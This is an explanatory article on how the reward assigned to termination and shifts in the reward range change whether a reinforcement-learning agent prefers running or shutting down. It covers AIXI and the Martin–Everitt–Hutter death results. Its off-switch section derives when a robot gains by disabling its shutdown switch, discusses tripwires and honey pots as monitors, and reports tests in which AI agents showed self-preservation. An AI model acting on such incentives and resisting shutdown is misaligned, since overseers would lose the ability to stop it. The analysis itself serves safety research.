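# How the reward assigned to termination shapes an agent's preferences over bounded rewards

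## Rewards, returns and the end of a run

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a designer expresses a task as a stream of numbers called rewards, and a program learns to act in ways that maximize their sum. Many of these tasks can end, as when a chess game finishes or an operator shuts down a robot, and no rewards arrive afterward. The program still has to compare courses of action that end early with ones that continue, so the ending must have some value in the sum. Designers usually set that value to zero, often without writing it down. Whether zero is a good or bad result depends on the other rewards in the task.

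A robot that collects empty drink cans in an office can, at every step, either work or switch itself off for good. Working brings a reward between 0 and 1, higher when the robot picks up more cans. If a typical step of work brings 0.5, an off state worth zero is worse than working. But suppose the designer had instead scored the same work with a penalty between -1 and 0 for cans still on the floor. The task is the same, but now no step of work can do better than an off state worth zero.

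The can-collecting robot comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. In the chapter's version, the robot cannot leave the task. When its battery runs flat, it waits for someone to rescue it, receives a reward of -3 and continues with a full charge, so a flat battery does not end the run. Termination is the end of the agent's run, after which the agent receives no percepts (observations together with their rewards) and takes no actions. Shutdown is termination caused by an off-switch, an operator or the agent itself.

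### From single rewards to values

The agent is only the part that makes decisions, and everything else is its environment. The textbook counts a robot's motors and sensors as environment because the agent cannot change them at will. It also counts the calculation of the reward as environment, even if that calculation runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the task and so lies outside the agent's control. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward with the next observation. A policy is the agent's rule that gives the probability of picking each available action in every situation. The reward range is the interval that contains every reward the agent can receive while running, which for the can robot is 0 to 1.

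The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards in a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step it comes after r₁. If γ is 0.9 and the robot works for three steps with rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 1.382.

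Discounting keeps the sums finite. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to infinity, and so would a reward of 0.5, so the sums could not rank the two. With γ below 1, the stream of ones has a return of 1/(1-γ). When γ is 0.9, that is 10, and the stream of halves has a return of 5. Discounting also makes the return depend on when a reward arrives. In one of the textbook's exercises, a maze robot gets 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. Every escape has a return of 1, regardless of how many steps it takes. With γ at 0.9, an escape on the third step has a return of 0.81 and an escape on the tenth about 0.39, so a faster policy scores higher.

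Each run has its own return, which depends partly on chance. The value of a situation is the expected return from that point on under a given policy, which is the average over the ways the run could go, weighted by their probabilities. If a search finds one can (reward 1) 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, the expected reward of that step is 0.6. In this field, an agent "prefers" shutdown to work if shutdown has the higher value. The term doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or wishes.

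### Two ways to write an ending

The simplest way to represent the end of a run is to stop adding rewards. A run of three steps has three rewards, so its return has three terms, as in the sum above. This sum doesn't require a value for being off, but the rule programs usually use to compute returns does. Under that rule, the return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. For this to hold at the last step of a run, the return after that step has to be zero, and the textbook defines it that way.

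The other way keeps the sum infinite and gives the agent somewhere to go. On termination the agent enters an end state (an "absorbing state" in the technical literature), which it never leaves and in which the reward is the same at every step. Call that reward d. From the moment of entry the agent's rewards are d, d, d and so on, and the total value V of this stream follows from a short argument. After the first d, the agent faces the same endless stream again, one step later, so

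V = d + γV, and therefore V = d/(1-γ).

This total is the termination value. It is ten times d when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times d when γ is 0.99, so a per-step reward that looks negligible can outweigh the rewards from a long stretch of work. Some papers write the formula with an extra γ in the numerator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), for example, adds γd/(1-γ) to the last reward of a run, because it counts from the last working step and the end state begins one step later.

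The two ways of writing an ending agree only when d, the reward per step in the end state, is 0, which makes the termination value 0 as well. The textbook draws this as a chain of rewards +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, whose total is the same over the first three terms as over infinitely many, with or without discounting. This is why it says the value of the terminal state is always zero. Other choices of d are coherent, but they describe a different problem. The three-step run above has a return of 1.382 when d is 0, 2.111 when d is 0.1, and 0.653 when d is -0.1.

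This can change what the robot does as well as its score. Suppose that working gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, for a value of 5. If d is 0, switching off immediately has a value of 0, so the robot works. If d is 0.6, switching off immediately has a value of 6, so an agent that maximises value will switch off without picking up a can.

Designers may rely more than they realise on the zero reward after termination. In pole-balancing, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, one common scheme gives +1 for every step before the pole falls. The fall is bad only because the agent stops receiving that reward. In the textbook's golf example, each stroke scores -1 and the ball in the hole has a value of 0, so the value of any position is minus the number of strokes still to play. If the hole also gave -1 per step, with γ at 0.9, every position would be worth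 -10, including the hole, and the player would have no reason to sink the ball. The zero at the end is as much a part of the task as the penalty for each stroke, though it is seldom listed among the rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that many imitation learning algorithms assign it "often implicitly".

### Rescaling the rewards

Reward numbers have no natural unit. A designer who scores cans from 0 to 1 could have used 0 to 100, or 5 to 6. The usual rule is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes no preference. For runs that never end, the proof is short. If every reward is multiplied by a positive number a and then increased by k, the return G becomes aG + k/(1-γ), because adding k at every step forever adds k/(1-γ) to the return. This scales and shifts every policy's value in the same way, so their order stays the same.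 For example, if two policies for the can robot are worth 5 and 4, with γ at 0.9, then doubling all rewards and adding 0.3 to each makes them worth 13 and 11.

The rule is well known in the field. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) includes a version of it as a lemma: adding (1-γ)c to every reward raises all values by c and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The proof is an exercise in the textbook, and the next exercise is about whether the result still holds in a task that ends, such as running a maze.

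Adding the same constant to every reward does not, in general, preserve an agent's preferences when runs can end. The proof that it does requires every run to collect the constant at every step forever, but a run that ends stops collecting it unless the end state provides it too. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant avoids this problem because the zero reward after the end stays zero. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, give the problem with addition as the reason that subtracting the average reward from every reward, a useful training technique, had been limited to tasks without an end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that, in tasks that end, any amount left over at the final step from a change in rewards not depend on the agent's actions. A constant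 that stops with the run fails this condition whenever the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts.

### Self-preservation and the off-switch

The value of an ending matters in practice when agents can influence when they stop, and the concern in AI safety is that capable agents will have a good deal of this influence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued this in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low against its goal, and the robot will act to prevent being turned off. Omohundro meant the argument to cover any system that picks actions to achieve a goal, whatever its inner workings.

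Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). A robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, since it cannot fetch anything once it is off. This incentive follows from the task. Russell stressed that the machine has no wish to survive by nature and that nobody needs to build one in.

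Calculating the returns confirms this, provided that shutdown is likely enough. Let the robot receive 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step, let the end state give a reward of 0, and let p be the probability that someone switches the robot off on the way. A direct route of n steps has an expected return of (1-p)γⁿ⁻¹. If disabling the switch takes one step and carries no other penalty, doing that first has a return of γⁿ, because delivery is then certain but comes one step later. Disabling the switch is therefore better when p exceeds 1-γ, which for a γ of 0.9 means a chance of shutdown above one in ten. Below that threshold, the delay reduces the return by more than the protection increases it. The incentive lasts only until delivery, because afterwards the return is zero whether the robot is on or off. It also depends on the end state's reward being 0. If the termination value were large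 enough, the robot would do best if someone switched it off immediately.

The difficulty for safety is that shutdown is the last resort. Many proposals amount to watching a system and turning it off if it looks dangerous. A tripwire automates this by shutting an agent down when a stated condition is met. LessWrong's *Tripwire* gives the usual condition as signs of misalignment, meaning that the system's aims differ from its designers'. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea in *Superintelligence* was somewhat broader. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group on the book, Bostrom's tripwires test a system without its knowledge, and may examine its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing. Designers might add "honey pots", temptations that lead a badly behaved system to reveal itself.

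All of this assumes that the switch still works when it is needed. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that if a system preserves itself, its developers may recognise a dangerous level of capability too late to stop it from preventing its own shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research independently tested current AI agents under difficult conditions and saw self-preserving behaviour that echoed Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions.

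The argument that agents will preserve themselves has always had an exception. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, grants that it does not apply to "perverse" goals such as turning yourself off, but sets these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. Russell makes a similar hedge in his later book *Human Compatible*, writing that machines will act to preserve their own existence "given more or less any definite objective". On these accounts, an agent seems to be an exception only if it has a peculiar goal that mentions shutdown.

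*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that "the reward range parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive". Universal agents are idealised mathematical agents that no real computer could run. Death is the worst possible outcome for such an agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if the same rewards are shifted to between -1 and 0.

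## How shifting the reward range reorders long and short runs

Changing the reward range in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's result amounts to subtracting 1 from every reward. The effect doesn't depend on the agent being universal. Besides changing whether an agent prefers running to stopping, the subtraction can reverse its preference between two runs of different lengths that both last for a while. Subtracting much less than 1 is often enough to reverse that preference.

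### The value of a policy after a shift

Let the shift c be a constant that the designer subtracts from every reward received while running, with the termination value left at zero. A run of n steps then has the return

(r₁ - c) + γ(r₂ - c) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(rₙ - c) = G - c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

The last bracket is the run's discounted length, the sum of the discount weights of the steps for which it lasts. It equals (1-γⁿ)/(1-γ). With γ at 0.9, a run of one step has a discounted length of 1, a run of three steps 2.71 and an endless run 10. Averaging over all the runs a policy can produce gives the policy's value after the shift:

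V - cL

Here V is the value before the shift and L is the policy's expected discounted length. Policies with the same L lose the same amount and keep their order. If policy 1 has a larger L than policy 2, the two tie when c reaches

(V₁ - V₂)/(L₁ - L₂),

which is the extra return from the longer policy per unit of extra length. Below that point the longer policy is better, and above it the shorter one is.

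Three runs show how this works when γ is 0.9. Run A gives a reward of 0.9 per step for three steps and then ends, for a value of 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.439. Run B gives 0.4 per step forever, for a value of 4. Run C stops at once, so its value and length are both 0.

| Shift c | Run A | Run B | Run C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.439 | 4 | 0 | B, A, C |
| 0.3 | 1.626 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
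| 0.5 | 1.084 | -1 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 1 | -0.271 | -6 | 0 | C, A, B |

Runs A and B tie when c is 1.561/7.29, or 0.214. B ties with C at 0.4, and A ties with C at 0.9. The order is B, A, C for c below 0.214; A, B, C from there up to 0.4; A, C, B up to 0.9; and C, A, B above that. A shift of 1, which takes the range from [0,1] to [-1,0], reverses the original order.

The earliest swap is the easiest to miss. Between 0.214 and 0.4, the agent now prefers the short run to the endless one, but both A and B are still worth more than stopping at once. A designer who checks only whether the agent would rather continue than stop will find nothing wrong.

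Adding a positive constant to every reward is a shift with a negative c, and it favours long runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps of 0.9 are worth 2.439 and four steps of 0.1 are worth 0.344. Adding 3 to every reward reverses the order, making the four-step run worth 10.66 and the three-step run 10.57. All the rewards are positive both before and after the change, so the sign of the reward range doesn't determine which run is worth more.

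Because L is an expectation, a shift also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a robot breaks down for good after any step with probability q. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted length of its run, 1/(1-γ(1-q)), is 5.26 when q is 10% and 6.90 when q is 5%. Working fast earns 0.5 per step with a q of 10%, for a value of 2.63. Working carefully earns 0.4 per step with a q of 5%, for a higher value of 2.76. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward makes working fast better, by 2.11 to 2.07.

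### Paying the end state instead

All these swaps happen because the designer lowered the reward for the running steps but not for the end state. If the end state's reward also falls by c, the termination value becomes -c/(1-γ). Every run then loses c at every step forever, before and after it ends, so the total loss is c/(1-γ) whatever the run's length. With c at 0.5, the loss is 5, and runs A, B and C are worth -2.561, -1 and -5, so they rank in their original order.

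The designer could also leave the running rewards as they were and have the end state give c per step. An endless run has a discounted length of 1/(1-γ), so a policy of length L leaves 1/(1-γ) - L for the end state, and its value is

V + c(1/(1-γ) - L) = V - cL + c/(1-γ).

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting c from the running rewards produces the same order as giving a reward of c per step in the end state. With an end-state reward of 0.5 per step, the three runs are worth 6.084, 4 and 5, each exactly 5 more than in the table's third row.

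So c is the reward per step that the agent gives up by running. A policy beats stopping at once when V/L, its discount-weighted average reward, exceeds c. This average is 0.9 for run A and 0.4 for run B, so they fall below run C at those shifts. The average alone cannot be used to rank A against B. Run A has the higher average at every shift, but with no shift run B has the higher value because it keeps earning reward after A has ended.

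In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) tune the end state's reward by setting it to (1-γ) times a chosen termination value. They observe that for any two finite runs of unequal length, some termination value reverses the order given by the undiscounted sums. They advise lowering the termination value when rewards are positive and a longer run is better, and raising it when rewards are negative and the agent should finish quickly.

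An ending also fixes the zero point of the value scale. *Relative Value Learning* trains a program on differences between the values of situations, since only differences matter for choosing among actions in an endless task. But an end state has a value of zero, so the difference between it and a running situation depends on the running situation's whole value, which the program has never learned. The paper therefore rewrites the training targets to avoid that quantity.

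### When to stop

A value-maximising agent that can stop before any step makes the comparison each time. It stops when the termination value exceeds the value of the best policy that takes at least one more step, including policies that stop later. Suppose the agent can earn 0.9 per step for three steps and 0.4 per step after that. If c is below 0.4, it never stops. If c is between 0.4 and 0.9, it stops after three steps, and if c is above 0.9, it stops immediately.

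If rewards lie in [0,1] and termination has a value of zero, continuing never has negative value, so the agent never has a reason to stop. When every future reward is 0, stopping and continuing have equal value.

When rewards lie in [-1,0], continuing can never have a positive value, so the agent stops at once unless it can continue with a reward of 0 at every step. This assumes that stopping is immediate and carries no penalty. If the off-switch is three steps away and each step brings a reward of -0.9, then with a discount factor of 0.9, reaching it has a return of -2.439. Staying put at -0.1 per step forever has a return of -1, so the agent keeps running, even though no state is better than the end state.

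When rewards lie in [-1,1], the range alone doesn't determine whether an agent prefers long or short runs. Suppose a task gives -0.5 per step for k steps and 1 per step forever after. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 15γᵏ - 5, which is 0.23 when k is 10 and -0.29 when k is 11. If termination is worth 0, the agent continues when k is 10 but terminates immediately when k is 11.

The rule is simplest when every step before termination brings the same reward r, so that running forever is worth r/(1-γ). Yin and colleagues prove that this value is the threshold in deterministic tasks. Longer runs are better when the termination value is below it, and shorter runs are better when the termination value is above it. With the usual termination value of zero, only the sign of r matters. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement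 Learning*, accordingly describe tasks with a uniform positive reward as ones where the agent should take as many steps as possible, and tasks with a uniform negative reward as ones where it should take as few as possible.

Robot designers use the effect deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant "survival reward" at every step to discourage early termination in a walking robot. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) keeps every reward term at or above zero, because a chance of termination would shrink penalties along with rewards. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that bonuses repeated at every step can favour delayed termination.

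### Multiplying the rewards

If termination has a value of zero, multiplying every running reward by the same positive number does not change how the agent ranks policies, including how it ranks them against stopping. Rescaling the reward range this way therefore cannot turn stopping from the worst outcome into the best.

Multiplying the rewards changes how much a later shift matters. If the designer rescales rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 100, runs A and B swap order at a shift of 21.4 instead of 0.214. A per-step penalty of 0.3, added to discourage delay, would reorder the runs on the old scale but not on the new one.

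When the termination value isn't zero, multiplying only the running rewards can reorder runs as thoroughly as a shift. Suppose the termination value is 2, equivalent to a reward of 0.2 per step in the end state when γ is 0.9. Runs A, B and C are worth 3.897, 4 and 2. If the designer multiplies the running rewards by 0.4, the runs are worth 2.434, 1.6 and 2, and run B drops from first to last. With a multiplier of 0.1, they are worth 1.702, 0.4 and 2, so run C, which stops at once, is best. Dividing the running rewards by ten has the same effect on the order as multiplying the termination value by ten. A designer who rescales rewards to stabilize training therefore has to rescale the termination value by the same factor to preserve the order.

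### Shaping rewards and the potential of the end state

A large literature deals with the same problem in reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards during training so that a program finds good behaviour faster. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding program that was rewarded for moving toward a goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward without ever arriving.

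Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a run, every situation between the start and the end contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount weight, so these contributions cancel. What remains after N steps is

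γᴺΦ(end) - Φ(start).

In an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change which policy is best in some task, apart from "the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory". That exception needs care when runs can end, because a utility applies to a whole outcome, while a reward applies to a single step.

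Subtracting a constant c from every reward is a case of shaping with the potential c/(1-γ) everywhere, because each step then adds γc/(1-γ) - c/(1-γ), which is -c. (Müller and Kudenko give the potential as c/(γ-1) because they add the constant.) If γ is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the potential is 5. If the end state has this potential too, Run A's leftover is 0.729 × 5 - 5 = -1.355, which is exactly -cL. Only the first term, which comes from the end state's potential, varies with a run's length.

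*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) traces this leftover term and shows that it can make an agent choose the wrong end state. In one example, the agent starts at a potential of 0 and chooses between two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should pick the second. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the wrong one whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

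The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. For a shift of 0.5, the step into the end state then adds -5 instead of -0.5, so run A loses 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 5 = 5. Run B also loses 5, spread over its endless steps, and run C loses 5 when it stops. This is the same correction as subtracting c from the end state's reward, but applied all at once. Forbes and colleagues note that it works even when runs end at different times.

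Grześ's conference slides compare this condition with two weaker ones. Grześ's doctoral thesis set the shaping reward to zero on the final step, and Ng and colleagues required it to be zero after the goal. A constant shift shows why neither is enough. Under the thesis's condition, run A loses 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and run B still loses 5, so length still matters. Ng and colleagues' condition only keeps the end state's own reward at zero, which is the convention that made the shift harmful.

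*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* now states the requirement of zero potential at terminal states as a later qualification to the 1999 theorem. The requirement is still easy to leave out. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) recommends constant shifts to make a learning program explore more or less, on the ground that they do not affect the best policy. Müller and Kudenko point out that this paper omits the requirement, so it misses that shifting all rewards by the same amount can change the best policy in a task that ends.

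The correction can cause problems during training. Müller and Kudenko warn that a large correction on the last step can draw a program toward any ending it has found, or drive it away from all endings, before it has learned which one is good. With c at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the correction is 50, while running rewards are at most 1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes another problem. In a task where only the goal brings a reward, setting the potential to zero at the end gives every run that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. Designers may then accept a changed best policy to speed up learning, and the paper adds a procedure to recover the original one.

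### Fixed lengths, endless runs and high discount factors

Every constant shift preserves the order of policies only if they all have the same L. One way to ensure this is to make every run last exactly N steps. Each policy then has L = (1-γᴺ)/(1-γ), so a constant shift doesn't change their order. A time limit alone isn't enough, because runs that end early can still differ in length. Even with a fixed length, some kinds of shaping can change the order, because the agent can influence the state in which the run ends, and so the potential left over.

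A time limit may also be there to make training convenient rather than as part of the task. *IncentRL* (2026) sets future value to zero at a true terminal state and requires designers to handle time-limit cut-offs separately. If a walking robot's simulation stops after 1,000 steps but the real robot would keep walking, setting future value to zero at the cut-off adds an ending that the task doesn't have.

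The choice of policy also has no effect on run length when the agent can't reach an ending, or when its actions don't change the chance of ending. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) relies on the endless case. Its method subtracts the average reward from every reward, which shifts all values by the same amount and speeds up learning. In one example, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 on one step and 0 on the other two, for an average of 1. With γ at 0.99, the value just after collecting the 3 is 98.99 without centring and -1.01 with it. This difference doesn't affect behaviour in an endless loop. If the loop had an exit worth zero, an agent trained on the original rewards would never take it, but one trained on the centred rewards would leave right after collecting the 3.

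Raising γ towards 1 increases the effect of a shift on run B far more than on run A. A's discounted length can't exceed 3, but B's is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The shift at which A overtakes B therefore rises from 0.214 when γ is 0.9 to 0.385 when it is 0.99 and 0.398 when it is 0.999. B still falls behind stopping (C) at a shift of 0.4, so the range of shifts in which B ranks between A and C almost disappears. Raising γ also makes B much worse than stopping once the shift passes 0.4. At a shift of 0.41, B is worth -0.1 when γ is 0.9 and -10 when γ is 0.999.

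If the designer instead fixes the termination value as a lump sum, changing the discount factor can reverse the agent's preference about shutdown even if the rewards stay the same. When γ was 0.9, a termination value of 6 made the can robot abandon work worth 0.5 per step. When γ is 0.99, that value is equivalent to only 0.06 per step, so the robot keeps working.

Even when γ is close to 1, an agent may not make the choice that an undiscounted sum would favour. Yin and colleagues give an example with two non-terminal states and a terminal state. From the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, with a reward of -1 either way. From the second, it can return to the first for a reward of γ or end the run for a reward of -1. Starting from the first state, alternating between the two forever has a discounted value of -1, while moving to the second and ending the run has a value of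 -1-γ. The agent therefore never ends the run, however close γ is to 1. The undiscounted sum favours ending it, because each round trip loses 1-γ and the total loss grows without limit. If termination has a value of 2/γ instead of zero, ending the run is worth -1+γ, so the agent ends it.

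## Death as missing probability in the universal agent AIXI

In the examples so far, the designer decided where a run could end and what the ending was worth. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied universal agents, whose designers specify no endings. The best known, AIXI, considers every model of its surroundings that a computer program can express, and some of those programs stop making predictions partway through. Martin and colleagues interpret the resulting missing probability as the agent's chance of termination, which they call death. They proved that this kind of ending always has a value of zero.

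### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn any computable environment from experience. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It starts with a list of environment models but no knowledge of its task. Each model takes the history (all past actions and percepts) and the next action, and assigns a probability to each percept that could follow.

Every model has a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A 10-bit model starts at 1/1,024 and a 12-bit model at 1/4,096. After each step, AIXI multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the percept that arrived. Suppose the 10-bit model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the next three percepts, while the 12-bit model predicts all three with certainty. The 10-bit model's weight falls to 1/8,192, while the 12-bit model's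 weight stays at 1/4,096, which is now twice as large.

The mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the weighted average of all the models' predictions. AIXI takes the action that would have the highest value if percepts followed ξ. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can do this exactly, whichever programming language sets the weights. AIXI serves as an ideal for reasoning about very capable agents.

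AIμ is a simpler version of AIXI that knows the true environment, μ, from the start and picks the policy with the highest value in it. Martin and colleagues prove their results about the reward range for AIμ, so the behaviour in those results can't come from mistaken beliefs.

### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

A program on AIXI's list need not produce another percept. It can halt, or it can loop forever without any output, and *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal post on the subject, traces the missing probability to these two cases. Suppose that after the can robot's action "search", a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a percept with reward 1 and 0.3 to a percept with reward 0. In the remaining 20% of cases its program halts. The probabilities of the percepts add up to 0.8, which makes the model a semimeasure, an assignment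 of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the semimeasure loss:

L = 1 - (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.2.

A semimeasure also gives a number to each whole sequence of percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this number is the probability of seeing a sequence that begins that way, whatever comes after. These probabilities show where in a sequence the loss occurs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a model for strings of zeros and ones in which every string of n digits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. The strings "0" and "1" have a probability of 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing at the first digit. The strings "00" and "01" have 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 for "0", so no more is lost at the second digit. The same holds for every later digit, so the sequence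 has a probability of 1/2 of having no digits at all and 1/2 of continuing forever.

The defective models stay in the mixture ξ because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, any attempt to approximate it has to list its models, and no algorithm can determine which programs on the list give probabilities that add up to 1. The obstacle is the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The defective models' loss therefore carries over to the mixture. If a model with a loss of 0.2 holds 40% of the current weight and the other models have no loss, the loss of ξ is 0.08.

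A designer could also fill the gap afterwards by dividing each probability by the total. For the can robot, this turns 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. This step, called Solomonoff normalisation, removes any chance of ending from the model. It also gives up a useful property of the original probabilities, which is that a program can approach them from below, because running the models for longer can only add probability. Leike and Hutter list the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior, the counterpart of ξ for pure prediction, among the quantities that no program can approach from below.

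This mathematics does not require interpreting the missing probability as an ending. Leike and Hutter used the phrase "the environment ended" informally and declined to debate whether a real environment should have a chance of ending. A year later, Martin and colleagues adopted this interpretation as a definition, and Wyeth and Hutter have since questioned it.

### Two definitions of death

Under Martin and colleagues' first definition, an agent dies at a step if the environment produces no percept there, and the probability of this is the semimeasure loss. They reason that a policy maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so without a new percept the policy has no input and the interaction between agent and environment halts. The definition can represent any pattern of death probabilities, however they depend on the history, because some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

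The paper's second definition of death is an end state. Universal agents work with histories rather than a list of states, so the paper builds the end state from a special percept. Once this percept appears, it recurs at every later step with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Its reward affects the agent's behaviour, but its observation does not.

Together the definitions seem to allow two kinds of death, since an environment with an end state could also have some probability missing. Theorem 5 resolves this by showing that any environment μ with semimeasure loss can be replaced by an environment μ′ in which the probabilities add up to 1 and every policy has the same value as in μ. In μ′, every ordinary percept keeps its probability, and the missing probability goes to a new percept with a reward of 0, which then repeats forever.

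A policy's value is the sum of all possible rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight and by the probability of the history that leads to it. The proof splits this sum for μ′ into two parts. The terms for histories that contain only ordinary percepts are identical to those in μ. Once a history has reached the new percept, its reward is 0, so the remaining terms are all 0.

For the can robot, suppose every step has the probabilities above and γ is 0.9. The value V of working then satisfies

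V = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V,

which gives 1.79. Adding the end state contributes 0.2 × 0 to the right-hand side, so V stays the same. If the end state gave 0.1 per step, it would be worth 1 on arrival, and V would rise to 2.5. Normalising the probabilities would raise V to 6.25, because the robot would then work forever.

Theorem 5 depends on how one defines value. Hutter's original definition for endless runs, the iterative value function, takes the total reward over the first m steps, counts only histories that last all m steps, and then lets m grow without limit. A run that ends therefore contributes nothing, even if the agent received rewards before the end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, followed by zeros forever. Under the iterative definition, the first action is worth 0,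 so the agent takes the second and forgoes almost all the available reward.

The same definition would also cancel penalties. An action that gives a reward of -1 and then ends the run would be worth 0, the same as ending the run at once. In μ′, where every history goes on forever, that action would be worth -1, so the two environments would no longer match.

Martin and colleagues instead use the recursive value function, which counts every reward the agent receives. Leike and Hutter had recommended it partly for its computability. With it, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy for an endless run.

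### Why the reward range decides

If an action leads to certain death, every percept after it has probability 0. The action's value is a sum in which each term is multiplied by one of these probabilities, so the value is also 0. This is Lemma 6, and the two theorems about behaviour follow almost directly from it. Both assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0.

Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. The action with a non-zero value must then have a positive value, which is higher than the value of 0 for certain death. AIμ therefore never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death.

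Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Any action that leaves a chance of another percept has a negative value, because that percept brings a negative reward and no later reward can make up for it. Certain death is still worth 0, which is now the highest value available. AIμ therefore takes an action that leads to certain death whenever it has one. The paper's tentative tripwire proposal builds on this result.

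If we subtract 2 from each of the can robot's rewards, the other theorem applies. The rewards become -1 and -2, and the value of working falls from 1.79 to -3.93. The probabilities and the expected number of cans collected stay the same. Using an off-switch that works at once is now better than working, though it was worse before the subtraction.

The subtraction has this effect because it acts only on percepts that arrive, and death produces none. Death's implicit reward of zero comes from a missing term in a sum and is, as Martin and colleagues put it, "nowhere explicitly represented" in the agent or its models. The effect requires only that the models predict fewer percepts after some actions than after others, so the agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death.

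Martin and colleagues call the dependence on the reward range surprising and treat it as a peculiarity of universal agents, since shifting the rewards is harmless in a standard setup where the probabilities add up to 1. Leike and Hutter attach the same condition to their remark that designers can rescale rewards freely. But Theorem 5 shows that this condition isn't quite right, because the probabilities in μ′ add up to 1 and subtracting a constant from every reward except the end state's still changes what the agent does in μ′.

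As in an ordinary task that can end, the cause is therefore that policies differ in expected discounted length. Here that length depends on how much probability a policy's actions lose. For the can robot it is 2.86, compared with 10 for a run that can't end. Unlike the designer of an ordinary task, a universal agent's designer can't choose a set of models without endings, because no algorithm can identify such a set.

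A designer could still give death an explicit value. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to maximise any utility function that meets a continuity condition, including functions that assign a number to each history that stops. For the standard agent, that number is the sum of the discounted rewards received so far. To cancel a shift of c, the designer would also subtract c times the total discount weight of the steps the run missed.

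This correction can make the agent harder to approximate. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, a program can approach a policy's value from below, because each percept it discovers can only add to the total. A utility that depends on the missing probability can prevent this, since that probability shrinks as the program discovers more percepts. Reversing the sign of every reward causes a similar problem even without the correction. Each discovery then lowers the total, so the program approaches the value from above and typically can't approach it from below.

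### What the theorems leave open

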